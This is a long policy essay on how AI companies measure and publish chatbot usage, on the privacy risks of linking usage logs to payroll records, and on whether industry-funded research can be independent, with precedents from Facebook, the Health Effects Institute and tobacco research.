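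Anthropic publishes multilingual test results with its new models and says it increasingly uses prompts written by native speakers. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome the language pledge but worry that companies will treat it as a formality. Developers often translate English tests, and a translated health test may contain little about tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in most of the West. Some languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. Bhatia and colleagues want evaluators whom the companies have not chosen, and regular publication of detailed results. The first request is more important because the pledge lets each company choose its own tests. Even an excellent Hindi benchmark cannot show how many people in Bihar follow a chatbot's advice about a cough.

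Neither pledge covers whether chatbots affect self-harm among teenagers. A company that published figures on coding and office work but nothing on emotional support would have kept its pledge.

### How conversations become statistics

Anthropic's staff could not read a million conversations, and its users would object if they tried, so the company has Claude read them. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*

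1. Anthropic draws a random sample. For the fourth edition of the index it took about 1 million Claude.ai conversations from November 2025.
2. Claude reads each conversation and picks the closest match from O*NET, a US government catalogue of about 20,000 work tasks. If a user asks for help with a broken web page, for example, Claude looks for a task about maintaining websites. It also judges whether the user handed over the whole task, which Anthropic calls automation, or worked through it with Claude, which it calls augmentation.
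3. Software counts the conversations in each category and drops any category with too few conversations or users, so that no published figure points to one person.
4. Anthropic publishes the remaining shares, along with a dataset.

The method builds on Clio, an earlier Anthropic tool that summarises conversations without showing them to staff. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) tested Clio on nearly 20,000 invented conversations whose topics they already knew, and it recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

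Automated sorting can badly distort the figures for rare categories. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2,000 conversations in a sample of 1 million are about losing a job. The classifier finds 90% of them, which is 1,800, and wrongly adds 0.5% of the other 998,000, which is 4,990. The published figure would be 6,790, more than three times the true number, even though the classifier was right about 99.5% of the sample. With the same error rates, the figure for a category that really had 300,000 conversations would be only about 9% too low. Readers can therefore trust the figure for coding more than the figures for unusual categories, which include serious harms.

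OpenAI's closest equivalent is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, some of them economists from outside the company. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. Software removed personal details, and a language model then classified one message from each conversation. To check the classifications without reading users' messages, they had the model apply the same instructions to a public collection of chatbot conversations and compared the results with human judgements.

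ChatGPT usage data show why it matters whether a company publishes totals as well as shares. Work-related messages fell from 47% of the total in June 2024 to 27% a year later, but their number more than tripled because total messages grew from about 450 million a day to about 2.6 billion. The share alone would suggest that people were using ChatGPT less for work. The Economic Index reports shares of Claude use but not the total volume, so its readers cannot calculate whether the amount of each kind of use rose or fell.

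Shares of use can still be informative when compared with a baseline such as population. India accounts for 5.8% of Claude.ai use, second only to the United States. But it has nearly a fifth of the world's working-age people, so its use per working-age person is about a third of the world average.

Microsoft estimates what share of each country's working-age people use any company's AI products, starting with records from devices that run its software and adjusting for devices those records don't cover. For the second half of 2025, it put the world figure at about one person in six. The company's interest is partly commercial, since its *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide* (2026) presents a $50 billion plan to bring AI to poorer countries. The estimate's advantage over the other two is that it includes rivals' products, but it contains much less about what people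 do with them.

#### What outsiders can check

An economist can download Anthropic's dataset, recompute the published shares and regroup the tasks under different occupations. She can also try a company's classification instructions on public conversations and see whether she agrees with the results. She cannot sort the original conversations again, because the dataset contains Claude's classifications, not the conversations. She also cannot discover whether a programming mistake left a large group of users out of the sample, as happened with data Facebook once gave to researchers.

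#### Who is missing from the totals

Teenagers are missing from both companies' conversation studies. Claude.ai is open only to adults, and Anthropic disables accounts that seem to belong to someone younger until the user proves otherwise. OpenAI's researchers left out users who had given an age under 18. Both decisions have good privacy reasons, but as a result neither company's studies provide evidence about the largest group of people affected by the self-harm question.

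Each company's totals also cover only its own products, and OpenAI's sample excluded its business plans, where much paid work takes place.

Companies' records of AI use contain hardly any trace of displaced workers. When a publisher stops paying a translator and uses a chatbot, the publisher's conversations raise translation's share of recorded use. The translator doesn't appear in the records unless she opens an account herself, perhaps to rewrite her CV, and then she appears only as a new user. The records also miss what happens after a conversation ends. The company can see that someone asked for a contract and received one, but not whether he signed it or whether a lawyer lost a client.

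### What payroll and official records add

Payroll and official records include people who have never used a chatbot, but they seldom show who uses AI. Researchers instead score each occupation's exposure, meaning the share of its tasks that AI could do or already does, and then compare workers in high-scoring and low-scoring jobs.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, three Stanford researchers, use monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, which show who is employed, at what age and in what job. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A year earlier, the first version of the research put the gap at 13%. Part of the gap could come from growth among the peers, and, as the title indicates, it is not evidence of mass unemployment.

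The 2025 version compared workers inside the same firm, so that one company's bad year would not look like an effect of AI. The researchers also used the Economic Index's split between automation and augmentation. Employment fell in occupations where people mostly used Claude to automate tasks, and they found no similar fall where people mostly used it as an aid. Neither Anthropic nor ADP could have found this pattern alone, and nobody had to link individuals' records.

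The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than elsewhere since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure.

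The American and French results are fairly consistent, because if firms keep their existing staff and hire fewer beginners, young workers fall behind while total headcount hardly changes. But the Canadian result raises the possibility that something other than AI, such as a weak economy, is holding back young people everywhere. The three countries' labour markets differ, so each study could also be right about its own country.

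#### What a link would settle

An exposure score is the same for every accountant, including those whose employers have banned chatbots. If researchers knew which employers used AI, and from what date, they could test whether AI explains the American gap. If half the employers of exposed young workers had adopted AI, and AI caused the whole 19% gap, the gap should be about 38% at those employers and close to zero at the rest. If the gap were 19% at both, AI would be a poor explanation.

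A Danish study shows that such a link is possible. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations about their chatbot use and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. They found no effect on either and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Their data end in 2024, before AI agents could do a day's work unaided, so the study is now more useful as an example of the method than as a guide to the labour market. It also relies on workers' own reports of their use. Company logs would be more accurate and would show what the workers used AI for.

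Matching AI usage logs to payroll records by employer would be the least intrusive way to link them. AI companies know which firms hold business accounts, and payroll companies have records for the same firms, so they could match the data without sharing workers' names. Employers may object to revealing how much AI they use, and the linked data would miss everyone who uses a personal account at work.

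Joining the two sets of records by person would be much more informative but also much more dangerous. It would require a shared identifier, such as an email address, and whoever held the joined file could learn that a named employee had asked a chatbot about depression, a divorce or how to start a union. Removing the names would not solve this, because people can be identified from what they type, and they tell chatbots a good deal more than they type into search engines. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with their names replaced by numbers. New York Times reporters soon traced one number to a 62-year-old widow in Georgia from her searches about her town, her relatives and her ailments.

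OpenAI's researchers tried a cautious way of linking people's AI use to other information about them. They matched about 130,000 ChatGPT users to outside data on education and occupation inside a clean room, a closed system in which researchers can run approved queries but cannot see individual records. The system returned results only for groups of at least 100 people. Medicine has gone further, with networks in which each hospital or insurer keeps its own records and returns only totals.

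These protections can leave small groups out of the published results. India's 5.8% share of a million conversations is 58,000. If one in 5,000 of those is in a particular minority language, that language would have about 12 conversations. A publisher that drops any category with fewer than 15 would leave it out, and the policymakers whom the New Delhi pledge is meant to inform would get no results for its speakers. The company could take a larger sample, but it would have to decide that including these speakers was worth the effort.

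### Two precedents from social media

Facebook, now part of Meta, twice let outside academics study its effects on elections, under very different terms. The table's New Delhi column refers to the pledge on usage findings.

| Decision | New Delhi pledge | Social Science One | 2020 election study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Each company, on the theme of work and the economy | Academics, within the limits of one dataset | Academics and Meta's researchers together |
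| Money | Each company | Charitable foundations | Meta paid for the data collection, but not the academics |
| Data | Each company | Facebook, which prepared a protected version for academics | Meta, whose staff handled the raw records |
| Method | Each company | Academics | Both, in plans they registered in advance; the academics had the last word |
| Review | No outside reviewer | An independent research council reviewed proposals | Scientific journals, plus an outside observer |
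| Publication | Each company | Academics, without Facebook's approval | Academics; Meta could object on legal or privacy grounds |
| Action | Nobody has to act | Nobody had to act | Nobody had to act |

#### Social Science One

Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford set up Social Science One in April 2018. Weeks earlier, the public had learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users through an academic's personality quiz. Facebook needed to show that it could work with researchers safely, and the researchers wanted data they had never been able to get. Foundations with differing politics, including the Hewlett and Charles Koch foundations, agreed to pay. The Social Science Research Council, a US non-profit, would organise the review of proposals, and Facebook would have no say over who received grants or what they published.

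Facebook did not deliver the full dataset on time, though the arrangement was strong on paper. In April 2019 the first 12 teams won grants to study how people shared news and false stories, but they still lacked the full data they needed. Facebook's lawyers and engineers were trying to satisfy European privacy law and avoid a second Cambridge Analytica scandal. In August the foundations gave the company until 30 September to deliver the full data. Facebook missed the deadline, and the foundations began to wind down their support. That December, European academics who advised the project publicly called the situation untenable.

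Facebook released the data in February 2020, 22 months after the announcement. The dataset covered 38 million web addresses that people had shared on Facebook since the start of 2017, with counts of how many users had seen, clicked or shared each one, broken down by country, age, sex and, for Americans, political leaning. Facebook had added random noise to the counts (a technique called differential privacy) so that nobody could work out whether a particular person was in them. The noise was small compared with the counts for popular links but could be larger than those for obscure ones. King and a colleague had to develop new statistical methods to correct for it, since such noise makes real relationships look weaker than they are.

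In September 2021 Facebook admitted a much worse problem with the data it had given researchers. It had left out about half of its US users, those whose political leaning it could not detect. For more than a year, researchers had treated the data as covering the American public, when it covered only the politically engaged half. Any estimate of how much political news Americans saw would probably have been too high if it used the US figures. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error.

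Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, found the discrepancy by comparing the dataset with a separate report that Facebook had recently begun to publish on its most widely viewed posts. The noise, the peer review and the foundations' money had not exposed the mistake, and the second source that did so existed almost by accident. To check the Economic Index in the same way, an outsider would need a second count of Claude use, such as a survey or device records from another company. Microsoft's estimates might serve as a rough check on the number of users, but not on what they do.

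The foundations' withdrawal is harder to judge. They used the only power they had, and Facebook released the data about four months later. But Facebook had been working on the release all along, so the threat may have hurried it or made no difference. The withdrawal left the academics with less money when the data arrived.

#### The 2020 election study

Meta brought in academics to study the 2020 US presidential election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led a team of 17 outside researchers, who took no money from Meta. They designed the studies with Meta staff and registered their plans before seeing the results. The academics had the final say when the two sides disagreed about a paper.

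Access of this kind allowed experiments that no outsider could run. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a three-month study of about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, which moved consenting users from the usual algorithmic feed to one that showed the newest posts first. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw more political posts, and the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Their political attitudes did not change measurably. In another experiment, about 23,000 users saw a third fewer posts from people and pages that shared their politics, with no measurable effect on how hostile they felt towards the other side.

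These results are informative and come from a strong design, but they answer a narrower question than most people were asking. The researchers changed individual users' feeds for three months while everyone else's stayed the same. If ranking algorithms had altered politics over a decade by changing what newspapers and politicians chose to publish, users with the new feed would still have been affected, so the comparison would have missed that effect. A chatbot trial that takes away individual teenagers' accounts for a few weeks would have the same weakness.

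Meta agreed to an outside observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who could attend meetings and question both sides. In *Independence by permission* (2023), he judged the work rigorous and the findings trustworthy, but advised against using the project as a model for later research. Meta's staff knew what data existed and how its systems worked, and the academics had to rely on them to learn which questions they could ask. The academics could decide what to say about any result, but they had limited ability to notice studies that nobody had proposed. The first four papers also took almost three years to publish, and by then Meta had changed its products considerably.

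Meta could not edit those papers, but its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, presented them to the press as further evidence that its platforms did not by themselves cause harmful polarisation. Several of the academics thought this went beyond their findings.

A more serious dispute followed in September 2024. Around election day in November 2020, partway through the experiment, Meta had introduced dozens of emergency changes to Facebook's ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, found that Facebook users' views of untrustworthy news sources fell by about a quarter after the changes. The comparison group used the ordinary feed, so the experiment had compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that was showing fewer untrustworthy sources than usual. Some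 of the algorithm's apparent protection against misinformation came from measures that Meta later switched off, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the algorithm normally protects people in this way.

Guess and colleagues replied that their paper had warned that the results might differ with another algorithm or at another time. Meta pointed out that it had announced the emergency measures when it took them. Both defences are fair but incomplete. The journal *Science* did not correct the paper but published the criticism with an editorial on the importance of context. The finding about attitudes may well survive, since the dispute is more about what people saw than what they believed. But neither the paper's readers nor its critics had a list of the changes Meta made during those three months, and the critics had to reconstruct their effect from outside. Researchers who study chatbots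 will face the same difficulty. A dated public log of changes to models and filters would contain no user data, but the New Delhi pledges do not mention one.

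## Can research paid for by industry be independent?

The academics who studied the 2020 election with Meta took no money from the company. Many other technology researchers do take company money, and evidence from other industries suggests that such funding affects results. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* describes a comparison of studies on sugary drinks, weight and type 2 diabetes. Most industry-sponsored studies reported no effect, while nearly all the independent ones found a link. *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent* reports a similar pattern in research on medicines, tobacco and chemicals, which persists after reviewers account for the studies' other weaknesses.

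Sponsors can produce this tilt without fraud. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company can fund scientists whose honest methods or interests happen to suit it, and the money then helps those scientists' careers. A company can also choose a convenient statistical standard. Meta's researchers once counted a benefit to users' well-being as significant if chance would produce such a result less than 10% of the time. In the 2020 election study, leaving Facebook cut votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, a result that chance would produce 1.5% of the time. After the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested, that probability rose to 7.6%, and they reported no significant effect. The correction was good practice, but under the 10% standard the same result would have counted as an effect on voting.

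A funding firewall is a set of rules that stop research funders from choosing the researchers, seeing results early or blocking publication. One of the longest-running firewalls covers research on car exhaust.

### The Health Effects Institute

In 1977 the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make vehicle companies test the health effects of their emissions. The companies were on poor terms with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pollution. According to Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, each side did research mainly to defend itself against the other, and knowledge hardly advanced. The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives wanted a better arrangement, and in 1980 they launched the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a non-profit that Greenbaum later led. Its first chair was Archibald Cox, the Watergate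 prosecutor whom President Nixon had ordered dismissed.

HEI's main rules are as follows.

- Money: the EPA and the makers of vehicles and engines each pay about half of the core budget.
- Board: the head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors agree on its members. The board then appoints the scientific committees without the sponsors' approval.
- Choice of studies: a research committee picks every study by competition. Sponsors can suggest priorities for HEI's five-year plans, but they have no say in which team gets the money.
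- Review: a separate committee examines the finished work and writes a commentary, which HEI publishes with the results.
- Publication: HEI publishes every result, whichever side it helps. Researchers can also write for journals, but they must give HEI a full report of every analysis they ran.
- Policy: HEI does not recommend pollution limits or take any other policy position.

People who choose a study tend to want it to succeed, so it makes sense for others to review it. The duty to report every analysis makes it harder to try ten methods and mention only the one that worked. The board kept HEI from taking positions on policy because it feared that people would read HEI's later results as support for any position it had backed.

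The sponsors keep some power because either side can refuse to renew its funding, as the foundations did with Social Science One. A car maker that dislikes one study can stop paying for all of them, but it cannot change that study. The companies and the EPA also watch each other, and each would object if HEI favoured the other.

HEI had two advantages that research on AI mostly lacks. The law required the companies to test their emissions, so they were going to pay for research anyway. And public agencies measure air pollution and record deaths, so scientists could study exhaust without the car makers' permission.

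GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, found that officials at both the EPA and the companies considered HEI's work objective and of high quality. HEI had completed only four projects by then, so the officials were mostly judging the arrangement rather than its results.

### The Six Cities reanalysis

A much harder test came in 1997, when the EPA set a national limit on fine particles, which are less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across. The agency relied on two studies. The Six Cities study, published by Harvard researchers in 1993, followed 8,111 adults in the north-eastern and midwestern United States for 14 to 16 years. The death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, and the difference was associated with fine particles. An American Cancer Society study of about 550,000 adults in 154 cities found a difference of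 17%.

Complying with the limit would be expensive, and industry groups and members of Congress demanded the original data. Harvard had promised its participants confidentiality. In April 1997 it asked the Health Effects Institute (HEI) to organise an independent reanalysis and offered access to the data, and the American Cancer Society later did the same. HEI's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes the work that followed.

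1. HEI's board appointed nine experts to oversee the work and ruled out anyone who had been affiliated with the two studies. It did not rule people out for holding an opinion. Two of the nine, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had already published doubts about the evidence.
2. The experts advertised for a team, and 13 applied. They looked for conflicts of interest, such as research done to support one side's position, close work with the Harvard scientists, or a part in writing the EPA's own review of the evidence. They chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.
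3. All the parties signed an agreement on the data. Harvard and the American Cancer Society kept ownership, and Krewski's team worked in a secure computing facility and had to return or dispose of its copies at the end.
4. The original scientists explained their files and commented on the plan, but they took no part in the reanalysis. They could publish a response alongside the results.
5. A special panel, made up of members of HEI's review committee and some extra experts, reviewed the work and published its own commentary.

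Krewski's team first checked a sample of the records and repeated the calculations. It got 28%, against 26% in the Six Cities study, and 18%, against 17% in the American Cancer Society study. It then tested whether other factors could explain the results. Adjusting for exercise, lung function and marital status changed them little. The link between fine particles and deaths weakened but remained when the team allowed for the fall in pollution during the Six Cities study, the similarity of neighbouring cities, or sulphur dioxide, a gas that also comes from burning fuel. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible.

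HEI published a confirmation that the EPA's critics probably did not want, along with a finding that gave the EPA a new reason to doubt that fine particles acted alone. Its publication of both is reasonably good evidence that neither sponsor controlled the result.

The reanalysis did not end the argument. Arnett (2010), in *The EPA's Fine Particulate Matter (PM2.5) Standards, Lung Disease, and Mortality*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, still called the associations weak. A 17% increase in risk is fairly small for one person, but in a city of a million people where 8,000 die each year, it would account for about 1,160 of those deaths if pollution causes the whole difference. According to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*, the study also came under attack in Congress and at the EPA as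 "secret science" because the personal health data stayed confidential. HEI had given independent scientists access to those data, but that did not satisfy critics who wanted them made public.

### Criticisms of HEI, and its money

The 1986 audit suggested that an independent institute will study some things the regulator doesn't need. The EPA considered at least 44% of HEI's research highly relevant to its current decisions, and the auditors advised the two to talk more openly.

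It can also be slow. HEI published the reanalysis in July 2000, in time for the EPA's next review of the limit but three years after the decision that caused the dispute. An AI company might replace its main model several times in that period.

HEI's work has also contained errors. In 2002, scientists found a problem in a statistical model used in many studies of daily pollution and deaths, including HEI's study of 90 US cities. HEI panels commented on new analyses of that study and of others that the EPA had selected. The corrected estimate of how much deaths rise on dirtier days in the 90 cities was about half the original. HEI published the correction in full, but its reviewers had missed the mistake in the original study.

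Affected people have little part in governing HEI. In 2025 its board had 11 members, mostly professors, lawyers and executives, and none was there to represent people who live beside busy roads. A separate council, which includes community organisers, advises on HEI's research with communities.

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) has also lost public funding. According to its annual report for 2025, the EPA's grants for air pollution research fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. The EPA's share of the combined total fell from 45% to 30%. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) gives its grant for 2015 to 2020 as $25 million, or about $5 million a year. The annual report does not explain the fall. E&E News' *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence* reports that the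 EPA also cancelled university research grants that spring, so HEI's loss may be part of a wider cut.

HEI also studies oil and gas production in a separate programme, whose sponsors include the EPA, ExxonMobil and Halliburton, according to HEI Energy. The EPA's payments for that work more than doubled to $5.1 million, so it paid HEI more overall. But if the EPA's air pollution grants stay low, car makers will pay for most of the research on car exhaust, and the protection that came from having two opposed sponsors will weaken even if no rule changes.

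The EPA may also make less use of the findings. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reports that the agency will stop its long-standing practice of putting a money value on better health when it sets pollution limits. HEI's researchers can still estimate how many deaths a limit would prevent, but that estimate will probably have less influence on the decision.

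### The tobacco industry's research council

US cigarette companies also paid for research through a separate body with respected outside scientists on its advisory board. In January 1954, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the companies published a statement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. The board awarded roughly $300 million in grants over four decades.

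Many of the grants went to sound work on the basic biology of cancer and heart disease, and much less went to studying whether cigarettes caused them. The companies could then cite the research as a sign that the question was still open. In a 1989 survey, most of the council's grant holders said that smoking causes serious and often fatal diseases, so the money had not corrupted their opinions, although the grants had funded work on other questions.

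The companies could also bypass the advisory board through "special projects" that their lawyers picked, some of them meant to produce expert witnesses for lawsuits. The companies dissolved the council under their 1998 settlement with US states. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that they had deceived the public for decades and had used the council to do it.

| Decision | Health Effects Institute | Council for Tobacco Research |
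|---|---|---|
| Questions | HEI's board and committees, after hearing from sponsors and others | Outside scientists for grants; company lawyers for special projects |
| Money | The EPA and vehicle makers, about half each until recently | Cigarette companies |
| Data | Researchers, but HEI can inspect everything | Researchers; the companies kept their own findings secret |
| Method | The researchers | The researchers, with lawyers involved in special projects |
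| Review | A separate committee, which publishes its comments | No separate committee |
| Publication | Every result | Grant holders could publish, but the council had no duty to report every result |
| Action | Nobody has to act, but the EPA can use the results to set limits | Nobody had to act |

An independent scientific board was therefore not enough. HEI also had separate reviewers, a duty to publish everything, no way for a sponsor to commission a study privately, and a second sponsor that wanted the opposite result.

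According to *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds designed this 1990s study of second-hand smoke to oppose a proposed workplace smoking rule, did the fieldwork and laboratory analysis, and did not disclose its full role. The study, which is separate from Harvard's similarly named one, concluded that people breathed two to four times as much smoke at home as at work. But most of its "smoking workplaces" restricted smoking.

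In a more recent example, Philip Morris International agreed in 2018 to fund the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World on condition that it studied "tobacco harm reduction", which covers products such as e-cigarettes, and not tobacco control more broadly. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* found that the original agreement described the foundation as "free from influence" by the company. The 2020 version changed this to "free from improper influence" and added that the foundation may exchange information with the company.

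### AI companies as funders

#### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI, the non-profit that held the workshop on AI and suicide prevention, began with multi-year grants from Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft, and now also receives money from philanthropic foundations. According to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, the main corporate money is for general support, so a company cannot reserve it for a particular project. Companies and non-profit organisations hold equal numbers of board seats. The board approves the overall research strategy, but directors do not decide what a project finds or recommends.

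These rules should stop a company from buying a particular result, but they are weaker than HEI's. Companies sit on the board, whereas HEI's sponsors only agree on its members. *Transparency and Governance* mentions no separate review committee and no duty to publish every result. Company partners also contribute annually, so one that is unhappy with the work can leave fairly easily.

Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the partnership in 2020. It said it did not find that membership had changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. A funding firewall does not address that complaint, which is about what companies do with the findings.

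#### OpenAI's grants and "grantwashing"

In December 2025 OpenAI offered up to $2 million for outside research on AI and mental health, in grants of $5,000 to $100,000. A week earlier its lawyers had argued in court that the company was not to blame for the death of a California teenager who had used ChatGPT. In *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, Matias and Epps (2025) accused the company of "grantwashing", which they define as giving small sums to research that cannot succeed because the company withholds necessary resources.

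The sums are small. The median research project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health was $642,918 in 2024, so OpenAI's whole programme is worth about three of them. Spread over the 3.3 million teenagers that the self-harm study would need, it is about 60 cents each. Matias and Epps expect such studies to be inconclusive, which would make the science look uncertain and so suit the company.

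Their complaint about data is more serious, because larger grants would not fix it. OpenAI has ways of detecting users who may be in distress, and Matias and Epps want it to give researchers protected access to its records. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a project run with the Center for Open Science, a US non-profit, in which Meta is sharing data about teenagers with four academic labs, but the labs cannot ask which posts the teenagers saw. Meta's own research had found that content related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, and 3.3% of what other teenagers saw. Even well-run studies by the labs could miss a harm of that kind.

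Company money can also drive away the people researchers most need to hear from. Matias and Epps found in their own projects that grieving families who blame a technology company refuse to talk to scientists who take its money.

The article includes no reply from OpenAI. The company could reasonably argue that small grants suit pilot studies, and that critics would have complained more if it had offered nothing. The timing does not prove a motive, and Matias and Epps leave open whether OpenAI's leaders intend to make the science less clear.

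The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company and owns a large stake in it, has since paid for a project that avoids some of these problems. The Child Mind Institute's *New project will develop tools to study youth mental health* describes a one-year effort to find measurable signs of young people's mental state while they use chatbots. The institute, a US children's mental health charity, designs and runs the project alone and will share all the data. The project will use chat histories with identifying details removed, but the announcement does not specify whether the histories will come from the young people or from AI companies.

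#### The Youth AI Safety Institute

Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates films, apps and games for families, launched the Youth AI Safety Institute on 5 May 2026. The institute will test the AI products that children use most, publish the results and write safety standards. Its funders include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest, as well as the Walton Family Foundation and several wealthy investors. Common Sense Media (2026) promises that the institute alone will control its standards and published results. Current employees and affiliates of funders cannot sit on its board of advisers.

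Before the launch, Common Sense Media had published assessments that identified risks to teenagers in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. Outsiders can check the promise by comparing later ratings with these. Google and Meta are not among the named funders, so it would be suspicious if the ratings of Claude and ChatGPT improved much faster than those of Gemini and Meta AI without a matching change in the products.

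The institute compares its work to crash tests for cars. In the United States, the government runs some of those tests and insurers pay for others. Insurers save money when cars protect people, so they have good reason to want strict tests. AI companies that pay for tests of their own products are in the position of car makers. The philanthropic money should make the institute less dependent on them, but the launch announcement does not give the amounts, so it is hard to tell how much less.

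Common Sense Media also campaigns for new laws, something HEI's rules would forbid. In January 2026 it joined OpenAI in proposing a California ballot measure on children and AI. An organisation that rates a company's products while campaigning with it will find it harder to convince people that a good rating is deserved.

A firewall also applies only to the funding it names. Interphone, an international study of mobile phones and brain tumours, received some phone industry money through the International Union Against Cancer. Its funders could learn the results no more than seven days before publication. *Mobile phones and head tumours* points out that several of the study's researchers had separate funding from phone companies in their own countries. The Youth AI Safety Institute's conflict-of-interest rule applies to its advisers, but the announcement mentions no similar rule for the outside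 groups that will help it test products.

### Copying the genome project's ethics budget

Matias and Epps also describe a larger alternative, which they credit to Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who led the White House science office for part of 2022. They want AI companies to commit 3 to 5% of their research budgets to independent safety science. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its leaders set aside the same share of its annual research budget for independent work on the ethical, legal and social questions that genetics would raise.

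The genome programme paid for research on privacy, genetic testing and discrimination, and trained many of the scholars who now work on those subjects. It also contributed to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which bars US health insurers and employers from using people's genetic information against them, though campaigners and patient groups deserve much of the credit. The law took 18 years to arrive and does not cover life insurance.

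The programme was less successful at influencing the genome project itself. The genome scientists' funders ran the programme, and it had no direct route to lawmakers. The chair of its main advisory group resigned in 1996 after disputes over the group's budget and independence, and the funders soon dissolved the group. Matias and Epps acknowledge the problem when they write that the programme kept up with emerging risks "at least at moments when projects had the freedom to challenge the genomics establishment".

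A fixed share would provide more money. A company that spends $10 billion a year on research would owe $300 million to $500 million, at least 150 times OpenAI's grant programme. If the company could not withdraw, researchers could plan long studies without the risk of it cutting their funding after a lawsuit.

But the genome project spent public money, and governments could instruct their agencies to set some aside. An AI company's promise would be voluntary unless a law required it. *How can the integrity of occupational and environmental health research be maintained* suggests independent research funds that industry must contribute to. Genome scientists also released their DNA sequences publicly, usually within a day, so critics could study the same data as everyone else. A share of an AI company's budget would not give researchers access to its records, and whoever spent the money would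 still need something like HEI's committees to choose and review the studies.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials of AI tutors gave very different results. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) found a large benefit. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found small gains in Tennessee schools that used Khan Academy, a non-profit learning site. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that a tutor lowered grades at a US university.

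| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | US university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor | Google's Gemini | Khan Academy with an AI tutor | A tutor built into courses |
| Who reported the trial | Google's own AI laboratory | Oreopoulos and Low | Liu and colleagues |
| How students used it | Teachers led its use for eight weeks | Students in 18 middle schools had access but seldom used it | Students of 30 instructors, in some sections of each course, had access |
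| Result | Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations | Small gains, much like those from Khan Academy without the AI tutor | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, and a fall of 0.37 would move the same student to about the 36th. The best result came from the company that sells the tutor, as a sceptic familiar with the research on sugary drinks would expect. Besides who wrote each study, a sceptic needs to know who paid for each trial, who chose the schools, and who could have stopped publication, and these results don't show that.

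The trials differ in so many other ways that the results could all be correct. Teachers in Sierra Leone made sure that pupils used the tutor, while pupils in Tennessee could ignore it. Suppose a tutor raises the scores of those who use it by 0.26, and one pupil in ten uses it. The average gain among all pupils with access would be 0.026, which most trials could not distinguish from zero. Low use would shrink an effect but not reverse it, so it cannot explain the fall at the university, where students may have let the tutor do work that would have taught them something. The trials also measured different outcomes, such as a maths test after eight weeks and a final grade in a university course, and the pupils were of different ages and in very different school systems.

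Bias could still be present, but showing it would take other evidence. Researchers could compare many trials of similar tutors, some with company funding and some without, as others did for sugary drinks. They would also need to know about unpublished trials. If a company ran 20 trials of a tutor that had no effect, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would show a statistically significant benefit, and the company could publish only that one. HEI must publish every result, which prevents this kind of selection. If companies had to list each AI tutor trial in a public register before it started, outsiders could count the trials that were never published.

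## How did medicine and aviation pool company data for public safety?

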